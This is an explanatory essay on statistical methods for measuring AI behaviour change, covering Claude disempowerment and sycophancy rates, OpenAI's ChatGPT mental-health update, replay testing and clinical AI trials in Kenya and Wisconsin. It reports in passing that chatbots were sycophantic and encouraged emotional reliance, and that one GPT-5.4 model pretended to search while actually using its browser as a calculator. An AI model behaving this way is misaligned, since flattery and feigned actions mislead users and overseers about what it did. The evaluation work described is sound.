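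The rise extended beyond emotional subjects. Software's monthly share of conversations was falling, and its correlation with the disempowerment rate in software was −0.92, so that rate must have tended to rise. Increases in subjects this different suggest a common cause, such as a change in the model, in users generally or in who gave feedback.

In mental health, the same correlation was +0.92. Sharma and colleagues say this is consistent with users preferring such conversations, although they could not rule out other explanations. The correlation is weak evidence for a preference, because almost any two quantities that rise steadily over the same 14 months will be highly correlated. Correlating month-to-month changes instead would remove most of the shared trend.

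### Who rates a conversation

Feedback adds a kind of mix that the transcripts cannot reveal. If users rate potentially disempowering conversations k times as often as others, then

odds among rated conversations = k × odds among all conversations

where odds are the share with disempowerment potential divided by the share without it. Suppose the true share is 1% in every month. If k is 2, the share among rated conversations is 2 / (2 + 99), or 2.0%. If k grows to 4, it becomes 4 / (4 + 99), or 3.9%. The measured rate nearly doubles with no change in how people use Claude or how it replies.

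Figures in the study suggest that k is well above 1. The first screening kept about 22% of a sample of rated conversations but only 7.4% of the general December sample. Comparing the odds implies that users rated conversations that pass the screening about 3.5 times as often as others, although the samples may come from different months. The rates in the two analyses therefore cannot be compared directly. A constant k would not bias the trend, but nobody has shown that k stayed constant.

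Better models make fewer basic mistakes, which might be one reason k grew. Users then have fewer failures to complain about, so the remaining conversations make up a larger share of the sample. The share of ratings that were thumbs up, which rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, allows a rough check. Suppose the only change was that some complaints about basic failures disappeared, and that none of those conversations had disempowerment potential. Every 100 ratings in the first month would then become about 90 in the last, and the measured rate would rise by 11%, for example from 4.0% to 4.4%.

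Most of that effect would have come before the steep part of the rise. Thumbs up were already 81.5% of ratings in May 2025, so the same calculation gives an increase of less than 3% between May and October. A drop in complaints is therefore unlikely to explain much of the steepening. The effect could be larger if users also stopped giving a thumbs up to routine technical answers they had come to expect.

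The rise in vulnerability has similar explanations. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives suddenly became harder. Greater openness can make a conversation look riskier just because the classifier has more information. It can also lead people to ask Claude for advice they would once have sought elsewhere.

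Users' behaviour can change Claude's replies as well. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise a user excessively, in conversations from March and April that year. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the guidance conversations in which users pushed back and in 9% of the others. If more users had pushed back, the sycophancy rate would have risen without any change in the model.

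### The releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, just before the rise steepened. Sharma and colleagues note the timing, but also that the increase took place over several months. If the new models' replies were the only cause, most of the change should have appeared as soon as people started using the models.

Slow adoption probably does not explain the delay, because Claude users change models quickly. The first 4.5 model came out in late September 2025, and by mid-December the 4.5 models handled 97% of conversations, while Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 together handled less than 1%. A new model could still have a delayed effect, because users might need months to discover that it gives more personal advice, and its reputation might gradually attract people who want such advice.

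Anthropic reasoned similarly about its programming agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

Tests give little evidence that the new releases were more sycophantic. Before release, Anthropic found Opus 4 about as sycophantic as earlier Claude models. Anthropic ran most of the tests only on Opus 4, but Sonnet 4 generally did better on the tests it was given. In later simulated conversations, described in an Anthropic post on user wellbeing, the 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Measured disempowerment potential still increased throughout the study period, which included the first weeks after Sonnet 4.5's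 release.

This evidence is limited because disempowerment potential also includes behaviour that a sycophancy test may not penalise, such as writing a complete message to an ex-partner on request. The releases may well have contributed to the rise, but their timing alone is weak evidence, and a change in how people used or rated Claude is at least as plausible an explanation.

### Narrow intervals and one yearly average

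Sharma and colleagues computed each month's interval with an ordinary bootstrap, resampling that month's rated conversations 500 times. With 42,857 conversations and a rate of 5%, the interval would run only from about 4.8% to 5.2%.

Every bootstrap sample is drawn from conversations that users chose to rate, so it has roughly the same mix of users, subjects and models as the original sample. The interval shows how much the rate might differ if the researchers had drawn other rated conversations from the same month. If the intervals for May and August do not overlap, the rated conversations almost certainly changed, but any of the explanations above could account for the change.

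The intervals may also be too narrow for their intended purpose, because one person can rate many conversations. Resampling users instead of conversations would account for this. Anthropic avoided most of the problem in its 2026 study of personal guidance by filtering its sample for unique users, which reduced a million conversations to about 639,000.

Pooling the whole year would have hidden the rise. In the invented example, the rate rose from 1.70% to 2.35%. With 50,000 conversations from each period, the pooled rate would be 2.03%, with an interval of 1.94% to 2.11%, which excludes both periods' rates. In the study, a yearly average would also have hidden the August peak. Because the sample contains equal numbers of conversations from each full month, the average would give October 2024 as much weight as October 2025, regardless of how much Claude's use had grown.

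### Data that could separate the explanations

The main explanations predict different results in data that Anthropic could collect:

| Cause of the rise | All conversations of the same users | Fixed prompts given to each model | Random samples of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new models' replies | Rate rises when they switch | Rate rises | Rate rises |
| New kinds of user | No change | No change | Rate rises |
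| Greater openness | Rate rises gradually | No change | Rate rises |
| Changes in who gives feedback | No change | No change | No change |

Several causes probably acted together. If so, the size of each change would show how much they contributed. Following the same users requires linking their conversations, but the study examined each conversation in isolation. Anthropic has said that user-level research could help it recognise harmful patterns that develop over time.

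The most useful fixed-prompt test for explaining the rise in 2025 would compare Sonnet 4 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Like the comparison of two ChatGPT versions in the next section, this test would hold users' messages constant, so it would not detect any change in what people ask.

Anthropic could take random samples without keeping conversations for longer. It could classify a sample each month before deleting the text and store only the counts by subject, model and severity. If it also classified each month's rated conversations, it could calculate k and see whether k was changing. When it next released a model, it could give randomly chosen users access a few weeks early and compare all their conversations with everyone else's in those weeks. The difference would include the model's effect on what people choose to discuss, which fixed prompts cannot measure.

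## ChatGPT's replies to users in distress, before and after an update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental distress. Three weeks later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that the update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. The cause of the rise in disempowering conversations with Claude is unknown, but OpenAI attributed this fall to a specific change, so how it compared replies before and after the update is especially important.

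OpenAI also estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15%, partly the same people, seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Ten months later, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the same 0.15% to 900 million users and got 1.35 million for suicidal planning or intent. The increase is due only to the larger number of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gave no newer share.

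### What the 65% compares

OpenAI estimated that the rate of replies that did not fully comply with its guidelines fell by 65% in challenging mental health conversations, compared with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The estimate is for "recent production traffic", meaning real use. OpenAI separately estimated falls of 65% for suicide and self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. For self-harm, it credited additional safeguards as well as the new model, so the update alone may not have produced that fall.

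OpenAI did not disclose the failure rates, so the 65% drop could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. It also did not disclose the number of conversations, the margin of error, the dates it compared or whether the two versions ran in the same weeks. It used randomised tests for the next version a month later and may have done so here, but its description fits a simple before-and-after comparison equally well.

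### Expert ratings and offline tests

OpenAI also published ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists of more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones. In a separate offline test, an automated grader scored both GPT-5 versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about each topic.

| | Live use: fall since the August version | Experts: fall compared with GPT-4o | Offline: compliance, August then October |
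|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50%, then 97% |

In the offline scores, failures on suicide and self-harm fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%. Failures on the other two subjects fell by 89% and 94%.

The three columns may disagree because they differ in the old model, the conversations and the judges. The experts compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, and agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Rating errors make a change look smaller, as constant classifier errors do in the Claude study. If raters catch 90% of bad replies and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, a fall in the rate of bad replies from 30% to 10% looks like a 47% reduction instead of 67%.

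The offline tests can exaggerate an improvement because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts, and 60 of those prompts are ones they both fail. On a test made of the old model's 100 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 40%. The test would leave out the 40 prompts that only the new model fails.

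The size of the measured improvement also depends on the choice of prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports separate scores for conversations about self-harm intent and requests for instructions. Failures fell by 47% on the first and 44% on the second, less than the 61% above. The new version did better on all the tests, which is good evidence that it handles difficult conversations better, but the tests cannot confirm that failures in everyday use fell by 65%.

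### Comparing successive weeks

The simplest way to measure an update's effect in live use is to compare the weeks before it with the weeks after. This uses all the traffic and includes users' reactions to the new replies, but it counts the effects of any other change as effects of the update. For example, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, between the two versions.

When the relevant conversations are rare, a change in the software that detects them can have a large effect on the measured rate. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that is the true share, and a detector finds 80% of these messages but also wrongly flags 0.01% of all the others. It then flags about 0.018% of all messages. If engineers halve the false alarms, the flagged share falls to 0.013%, a drop of 28%, even though users' messages have not changed.

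Changing the detector can also change the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of 10,000 severe conversations. If a broader detector adds 10,000 milder ones with a 1% failure rate, the overall rate falls by 45%, to 5.5%, even though the replies are the same. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the detector fixed or by running the new one on stored conversations from both periods. OpenAI warned that its future figures might not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep evolving.

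A news event can change the number of conversations and their content. Reports about a death linked to a chatbot may lead journalists and curious users to test it with messages that look like they come from someone in crisis. If the chatbot handles these test messages well, its failure rate falls even if its replies to people in real distress haven't changed.

Many students also returned to school between 15 August and 3 October, and their homework questions would lower the share of messages that involve distress. These questions would not directly change the failure rate within conversations about distress, but a different mix of users' ages and problems could, as with the changing mix of Claude users.

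Later data from OpenAI show how hard it is to separate the effect of an update from ordinary variation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in the GPT-5 Thinking models, which reason before they reply. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though the largest changes occurred between models.

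Some of the weekly variation must be chance. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, and 5.6 in 100,000 replies were unsafe on self-harm, which is less than one a week. The researchers also note that OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods.

### Assigning live users at random

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns each user to one version and runs both versions in the same weeks, so news, school terms and detector changes affect both groups. If the company changes the share of users in each group during the test, it must still compare the groups within each week to avoid the reversal that can occur in staged rollouts.

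The lottery makes the users comparable, but their later conversations may not be. Suppose the new version persuades some distressed users to call a helpline, and they stop writing. The conversations that continue may be the hardest, so the failure rate per conversation could rise even as fewer people receive a harmful reply. Counting failures per assigned user avoids this problem.

Rare failures also require very large tests. If the new version fails r times as often as the old one, and both groups are the same size, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

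f = 7.84 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

failures from the old version. For a 65% fall, r is 0.35 and f is 27. At 5 failures per 100,000 replies, close to the live self-harm rate of the Thinking models, that means about 550,000 replies from each version. Detecting a 10% fall would take about 30 million. Both numbers would be higher if several failures came from the same user.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes early A/B results as having wide error bars. Compared with the October version, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health in offline tests but slightly better in live use. It did worse on emotional reliance in both. OpenAI had low statistical confidence in both live results.

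A similar discrepancy arose with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. VentureBeat reported that the model did worse on self-harm in OpenAI's published safety tests. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm during live experiments and planned to investigate why the results differed. Live use may have been no worse, but a small experiment can easily miss a moderate increase.

### Cumulative and fixed-window measures

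A randomised test also needs a rule for how long to follow each user. Ankargren, Frånberg and Schultzberg (2024), in *It's About Time*, compared two common choices at Spotify. A cumulative measure counts everything since a user entered the test, so users who joined early contribute more time. A fixed-window measure counts the same period for every user, such as their first seven days, and leaves out users who have not yet completed that period.

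Suppose a new version prevents 10 harmful replies per 100,000 users in their first week, 6 in their second and 2 in their third, because users gradually find ways around it. Counting only each user's first week gives a benefit of 10 whenever the test ends. After three weeks, a cumulative measure gives 18 if everyone joined at the start, but 14.7 if a third joined each week. The effect in each week of use is the same in both cases, so the totals differ only because of when people joined.

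Ankargren and colleagues found that extra data can reduce a cumulative measure's power to detect an effect. But a cumulative measure uses data from the first day, so it can reveal a serious fault early.

A cumulative measure can mislead in a before-and-after comparison when the two periods differ in length. The August version was the default for 49 days, while the October version had been in use for only 24 when OpenAI published its results. Even if the daily risk had stayed the same, the share of users who had ever received a bad reply would have been about half as high under the new version. OpenAI reported the rate of bad replies instead, which avoids this particular error.

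Short measurement windows can miss harm that develops slowly. NPR described a woman who confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide. A weekly measure would split such a history into separate weeks.

### Replaying stored conversations

A third design tests both versions on the same conversations. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Every model gets the same users, subjects and dates, so a difference between two models cannot be due to any of these.

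Each conversation produces a pair of results, which McNemar's test can compare. It uses only the conversations in which one version fails and the other does not. Suppose that out of 100,000 conversations, both versions fail in 20, only the old one in 60 and only the new one in 20. Then

z = (60 − 20) / √(60 + 20) = 4.5

Two separate samples with the same totals, 80 failures and 40, would give a z of only 3.7.

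The old version should also write new replies in the replay setup, because its stored replies came from the live service. Comparing those stored replies with the new version's replayed ones would make differences between the replay setup and the live service look like a change in the model. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to such differences. Their replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2.

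Replay cannot show how users would have reacted to the new replies. A person who receives a better answer may calm down, argue or leave, but the stored conversation ends before any of that. The earlier messages include the old model's replies, which may already have led the conversation in a harmful direction. The sample also excluded Temporary Chats, which someone might well choose for a private conversation about suicide.

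Replay predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in harmful content, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's difficult test prompts. It was less accurate on exact rates. Over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate than assuming no change. For GPT-5.2, it predicted that unsafe self-harm replies would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the live rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

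The same study contains the most useful live figures from 2026, although they cover the Thinking models, not the default model that OpenAI updated in October. Unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2, sampled in December and January, to 3.7 with GPT-5.4, sampled in March. Given the approximate sample sizes, these rates represent about 10 and 26 failures, so the ratio of 0.74 has a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 1.5. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance rose 2.5-fold, from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, with an interval of about 1.7 to 3.9. That increase is too large to be due to chance if failures are independent.

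Replay had predicted 10.6 for emotional reliance. GPT-5.4 therefore did not seem more likely to encourage emotional reliance in the older conversations, which could mean that users had started to talk to the chatbot differently. But the replay setup may also have been unrealistic. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect setup, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. This one was off by a factor of 3, so different conversations cannot fully explain the error.

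Simulated users can supply the missing reactions. In 2026, the research lab Transluce tested 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations and found that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes responded poorly to fiction and roleplay about suicide. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI reported that about 99% of its newer models' replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm were compliant, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These tests keep the mix of users fixed, but another model writes the users' reactions, so real people may respond differently.

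### Changing only the date

A seasonal change in a chatbot's behaviour could come from its users or from the model itself, which often receives the current date in its instructions. A small test from December 2023 shows how to check whether the model is the source. Science Times (2023) reported that users were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy, although OpenAI had not updated it since 11 November. Some suggested that it had learned from its training data that people work less in December.

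Rob Lynch, a software developer, repeatedly sent GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task, telling it that the month was either May or December. He collected 477 replies for each month. In his results, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the difference with a sample of 240. He objected that a t-test was invalid because the reply lengths were not normally distributed. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that a test suited to such data found no significant difference. His objection to the t-test is weak because the average length of 477 replies usually has a close to normal distribution, even if single reply lengths do not.

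The failed replication is more important. Lynch's p-value corresponds to a z-score of about 5.2. If the effect was real, Arawjo had a 96% chance of finding it if he had 240 replies for each date, and still a 74% chance if he had 240 in total.

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference Lynch found, so something else may have differed between his two sets of requests. If he sent all the requests for one month before those for the other, a change in OpenAI's service could have affected only one set. Alternating the dates would prevent this. Using many tasks would also show whether an effect extends beyond one programming problem.

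Researchers could apply the same method to conversations about distress by replaying each one with a May date and a December date and comparing the failure rates. A difference would show that the model responds to the date. Even without a difference, failures could still rise in winter because people bring different problems to the chatbot then.

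## An AI assistant for clinicians in Kenya, tested against a concurrent group

OpenAI may have used a simple before-and-after comparison for its October update, but it helped run a study with a stronger design on a medical tool called AI Consult. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In January 2025, Penda gave it to about half of its clinicians. The others worked without it during the same weeks and served as a concurrent comparison group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

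The clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. AI Consult checks the patient's record in the background each time the clinician finishes part of it, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for advice the clinician may ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes the decision.

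### How Penda divided its clinicians

Penda assigned clinicians at random within each of 15 clinics, so both groups saw patients from the same neighbourhoods. The 57 clinicians with AI Consult handled 20,589 of the visits in the study, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. (The abstract gives a total of 39,849, but the groups add up to 39,579.)

The rollout had two periods. During the induction period, from 30 January to 28 February, clinicians got used to AI Consult while Penda made it faster and revised its instructions to prevent needless alerts. In the main period, from 1 March to 18 April, Penda also promoted the use of AI Consult. Colleagues coached each other, and clinicians learned how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers.

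A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group they came from. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error rates below follow from the reported reductions and the number of visits per error avoided:

| | Error rate in main period, without then with AI Consult | Reduction in main period (95% interval) | Reduction in induction period |
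|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 28%, 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) |
| Tests | 35%, 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) |
| Diagnosis | 35%, 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) |
| Treatment | 57%, 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) |

Physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. A larger concern is that they judged the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Some of the reduction may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

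Korom and colleagues write that AI Consult had a significantly greater effect in the main period and credit Penda's efforts to promote it. The evidence for a greater effect is weaker than it appears from the table. For treatment, the risk of an error with AI Consult was 0.873 times the risk without it in the main period and 0.957 times in the induction period. The ratio of the two is 0.91, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.01. The interval excludes 1 only for patient history, and for tests the effect was smaller in the main period. This is also a before-and-after comparison. The software had become faster and the clinicians more experienced by the time the coaching began, so a greater effect couldn't be attributed to the coaching alone.

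### What a before-and-after comparison would have shown

The physicians rated no visits from before the rollout, so a full before-and-after comparison of errors is impossible. Other data show how both groups changed during the rollout. AI Consult also ran on the comparison group's visits, where it recorded its alerts without showing them. The last column subtracts the change in the comparison group:

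| | With AI Consult, start then end | Without it, start then end | Change with AI Consult | Change relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a red result at the first check | 45%, 35% | 45–50% throughout | −10 points | About −10 points |
| Visits with a red result at the last check | 35–40%, 20% | 35–40%, 40% | −15 to −20 points | About −20 points |
| Typical length of clinical notes | 500, 600 characters | 400, 490 characters | +100 characters | +10 characters |

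A before-and-after comparison would have been roughly right for the red results, because the comparison group changed little, but badly wrong for the notes. An analyst with data only from the AI group would have attributed a 20% increase in note length to clinicians' growing experience with AI Consult, even though notes in the comparison group grew almost as much.

These figures start when AI Consult was already running, so they leave out any immediate effect. The initial gap of 100 characters may be such an effect, or the clinicians in the AI group may always have written more.

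### Why a concurrent group removes shared changes

Let A be the average error rate before the rollout, which random assignment makes equal in the two groups apart from chance. Let S be the combined effect of everything that later changes for both groups, and E the effect of the tool. After the rollout, the rates are

Without the tool: A + S
With the tool: A + S + E

A before-and-after comparison of the group with the tool gives (A + S + E) − A = S + E. Comparing the two groups after the rollout gives (A + S + E) − (A + S) = E.

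Suppose the error rate starts at 50%. An outbreak of an unfamiliar disease then raises it by 6 points, training for all clinicians lowers it by 2, and the tool lowers it by 5. The rate falls to 49% with the tool and rises to 54% without it. The before-and-after comparison gives a benefit of 1 point, while the concurrent comparison gives the correct 5 points, even if the analyst does not know about the outbreak.

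Conditions at Penda changed between the two periods, with visits across both groups falling from about 532 a day in the induction period to 482 in the main period. But the AI group's share of visits was almost the same, at 51% and then 52%, so combining the periods could hardly have distorted the comparison the way it did in the invented chatbot rollout.

The subtraction fails if S differs between the groups. Clinics along Thika Road accounted for 43% of visits in the AI group but 34% in the other group, so an outbreak there would have affected the AI group more. Korom and colleagues therefore also fitted models that adjust for clinic, which in effect compare clinicians at the same clinic, who faced the same local conditions.

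### Learning, contact and changes to the tool

The tool's effect can change over time even with a concurrent group. The fall in red results at the first check suggests that clinicians learned to avoid problems before AI Consult pointed them out. The main results therefore describe an average over roughly the fifth to twelfth weeks of use. The effect might keep growing or fade as the novelty wears off. Towards the end of the study, the rate of unresolved red alerts rose again among the clinicians with the highest rates.

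Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side, and one reported that better notes had a "ripple effect on non users of AI". If users passed on what they had learned, AI Consult also improved the comparison group, and the difference between the groups understates its benefit. This could explain the longer notes in the comparison group, but so could something unrelated that affected everyone, and the data cannot separate the two. Assigning whole clinics instead of clinicians would reduce contact between the groups, but 15 clinics are few for a randomised study.

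When Penda revised AI Consult's instructions, the same note could receive a different colour. If the hidden checks in the comparison group also used the revised instructions, that change cancels out when red results are compared between the groups. But the tool's effect on care still changes from version to version, so the results from the induction period average over several versions, some of them slow.

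### Visits to the same clinician

Some clinicians make fewer errors than others, so visits to the same clinician are not independent. The intervals in the results table do not account for this. Korom and colleagues also fitted a model using generalised estimating equations (GEE), which estimate how strongly visits to the same clinician resemble each other and give clustered standard errors. The model included clinic and the patient's age, sex and means of payment.

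After adjustment, the estimated reduction in treatment errors barely changed, at 12.2% (interval 5.1% to 18.8%). The reduction for diagnosis was 16.8% (6.9% to 25.6%). The reduction for patient history shrank to 25.3% (9.7% to 38.2%), and the 9.8% reduction for tests was no longer significant. On a logarithmic scale, the intervals were 9% to 39% wider than the unadjusted ones.

The correction for clustering matters much more in a larger sample. GPT-4.1 also rated all the visits, about 220 per clinician in the main period, while physicians rated about 30. Its ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, with an interval of 19.4% to 23.7%. A Poisson regression with clustered standard errors gave 19.9%, with an interval of 11.3% to 27.6%. This interval is 3.7 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, so the variance is about 14 times as large. That would correspond to a correlation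 of only about 0.06 between visits to the same clinician.

A GEE model of the same GPT-4.1 ratings estimated a reduction of just 12.8%. The model gives less weight to each visit when the clinician has many, so the smaller estimate may mean that AI Consult helped busy clinicians more. GPT-4.1 may also give better ratings to notes that clinicians wrote with advice from a related model.

### A later trial with patient outcomes

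A second trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians between April and July 2025 and reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

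Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%), so the odds of failure were 8% higher with AI Consult. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds were 23% lower with AI Consult, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The reversal probably reflects an uneven mix of clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the comparison group, while Kawangware had 329 and 24. The adjustment works like stratifying by clinic instead of by month, and the estimate favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted estimate is the better one, but it does not establish a benefit. The trial had enough patients to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

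Experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with AI Consult (interval 25% to 134%). This result supports the first study's finding that recorded care improved, but it also depends on what clinicians wrote down.

The trial began four days after the first study ended. If clinicians were randomized without regard to their earlier assignment, about half of the returning clinicians in the comparison group had already used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks. Any lessons they remembered from it would have reduced the difference between the groups.

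### Clinics that switch at random times

A health service that wants every clinic to have a tool can still randomise when each clinic gets it. In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites begin without the tool and switch to it in random order until every site has it. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the plan for a trial in Brazilian cities, justifies this design on the grounds that no site misses out and that services often have to introduce a tool gradually anyway.

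Because more sites have the tool in later months, the standard model includes a period effect to prevent confounding by period:

outcome = site effect + period effect + treatment effect + error

or, for site i in period j,

Y_ij = α_i + β_j + θX_ij + ε_ij

α_i is site i's own level, and β_j is the change all sites share in period j. X_ij is 1 if site i has the tool in period j and 0 if not, so θ is the tool's effect. The last term is random error.

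In this invented example, the tool does nothing, but general training lowers every clinic's error rate by 2 points a month:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20% | 18%, with tool | 16%, with tool | 14%, with tool |
| Clinic B | 24% | 22% | 20%, with tool | 18%, with tool |
| Clinic C | 22% | 20% | 18% | 16%, with tool |

Without the period effect, the model compares each clinic's months with and without the tool. The average error rates are 16% with the tool and 20% without it in clinics A and C, and 19% and 23% in clinic B. The model therefore estimates that the tool prevents errors in 4% of visits, although it prevents none.

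With the period effect, the model accounts for changes in the clinics that have not switched. When clinic A gets the tool in month 2, its rate falls by 2 points, but so do the rates in B and C. The same happens with B and C in month 3. The period effect therefore accounts for the decline, and the estimate of θ is zero.

This correction reduces precision. If the monthly rates have independent errors with variance σ², the variance of θ in this layout is 0.4σ² when the model omits period effects and 1.2σ² when it includes them, so the trial would need three times as many visits for the same margin of error.

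### When the effect grows with use

The standard model assumes that the tool has its full effect at once and that the effect stays constant. Users who learn from a tool violate this assumption, and the resulting error can be severe. Let δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ be the true effects in a clinic's first, second and third months with the tool. In the layout above, the model's estimate is, apart from chance,

θ = 1.2δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ − 0.3δ₃

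The effect in the third month has a negative weight, so a larger benefit in that month makes the tool look worse. Suppose the tool lowers the error rate by 1 point in the first month of use, 3 in the second and 6 in the third. The estimate is then −1.2 − 0.3 + 1.8 = +0.3, so the tool appears slightly harmful even though it helped in every month.

This happens because every clinic has the tool in month 4. The model compares clinic C, which has just switched, with clinics A and B, where rates are still falling as staff learn. It wrongly treats part of that improvement as a change that would have happened without the tool. Clinic C improves less in its first month, so it appears to do badly.

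*Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) shows that the constant-effect estimate is a weighted average of this kind in more general designs too. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) recommends that researchers allow the effect to vary unless they have compelling evidence that it is immediate.

One remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each month since adoption and then average them. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, call this average the time-averaged treatment effect. In the example, this estimate is correct, at −3.3 points, but its variance is 2.5 times that of the constant-effect estimate.

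The effect may instead depend on the calendar date, for example because a vendor updates the software at every site on the same day. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, found that the constant-effect model is fairly robust in that case. A model based on time since adoption can then produce an estimate with the wrong sign, and so can a calendar-time model when the effect depends on time since adoption. The effect of an AI tool may change with both at once, so researchers need records of software updates as well as adoption dates.

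### Stepped-wedge trials of clinical AI

The University of Wisconsin's health system used this design to test an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In the trial, 66 practitioners started using the scribe in three waves over 24 weeks (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). The model used practitioners in place of sites and included period effects.

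The scribe in the Wisconsin trial reduced burnout by 0.44 points on a five-point scale and documentation time by 0.36 hours a day, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. These outcomes concern practitioners' well-being, not patients' safety. The trial is stronger evidence that such a tool works than *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study with no control group to adjust for trends over time.

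The effects for individual practitioners also mattered, because the third wave started with an average burnout score of 2.74, compared with 2.36 and 2.33 in the other two. That wave waited longest for the scribe, so a simple comparison of all the weeks with and without it would have exaggerated the benefit.

Afshar and Baumann checked whether the effect changed over time and found little sign that it did, although with only 66 people they had limited power to detect a change. They could not control the vendor's updates and were not notified of them, so they tested for sudden changes in documentation and use over rolling two-week periods and investigated any they found.

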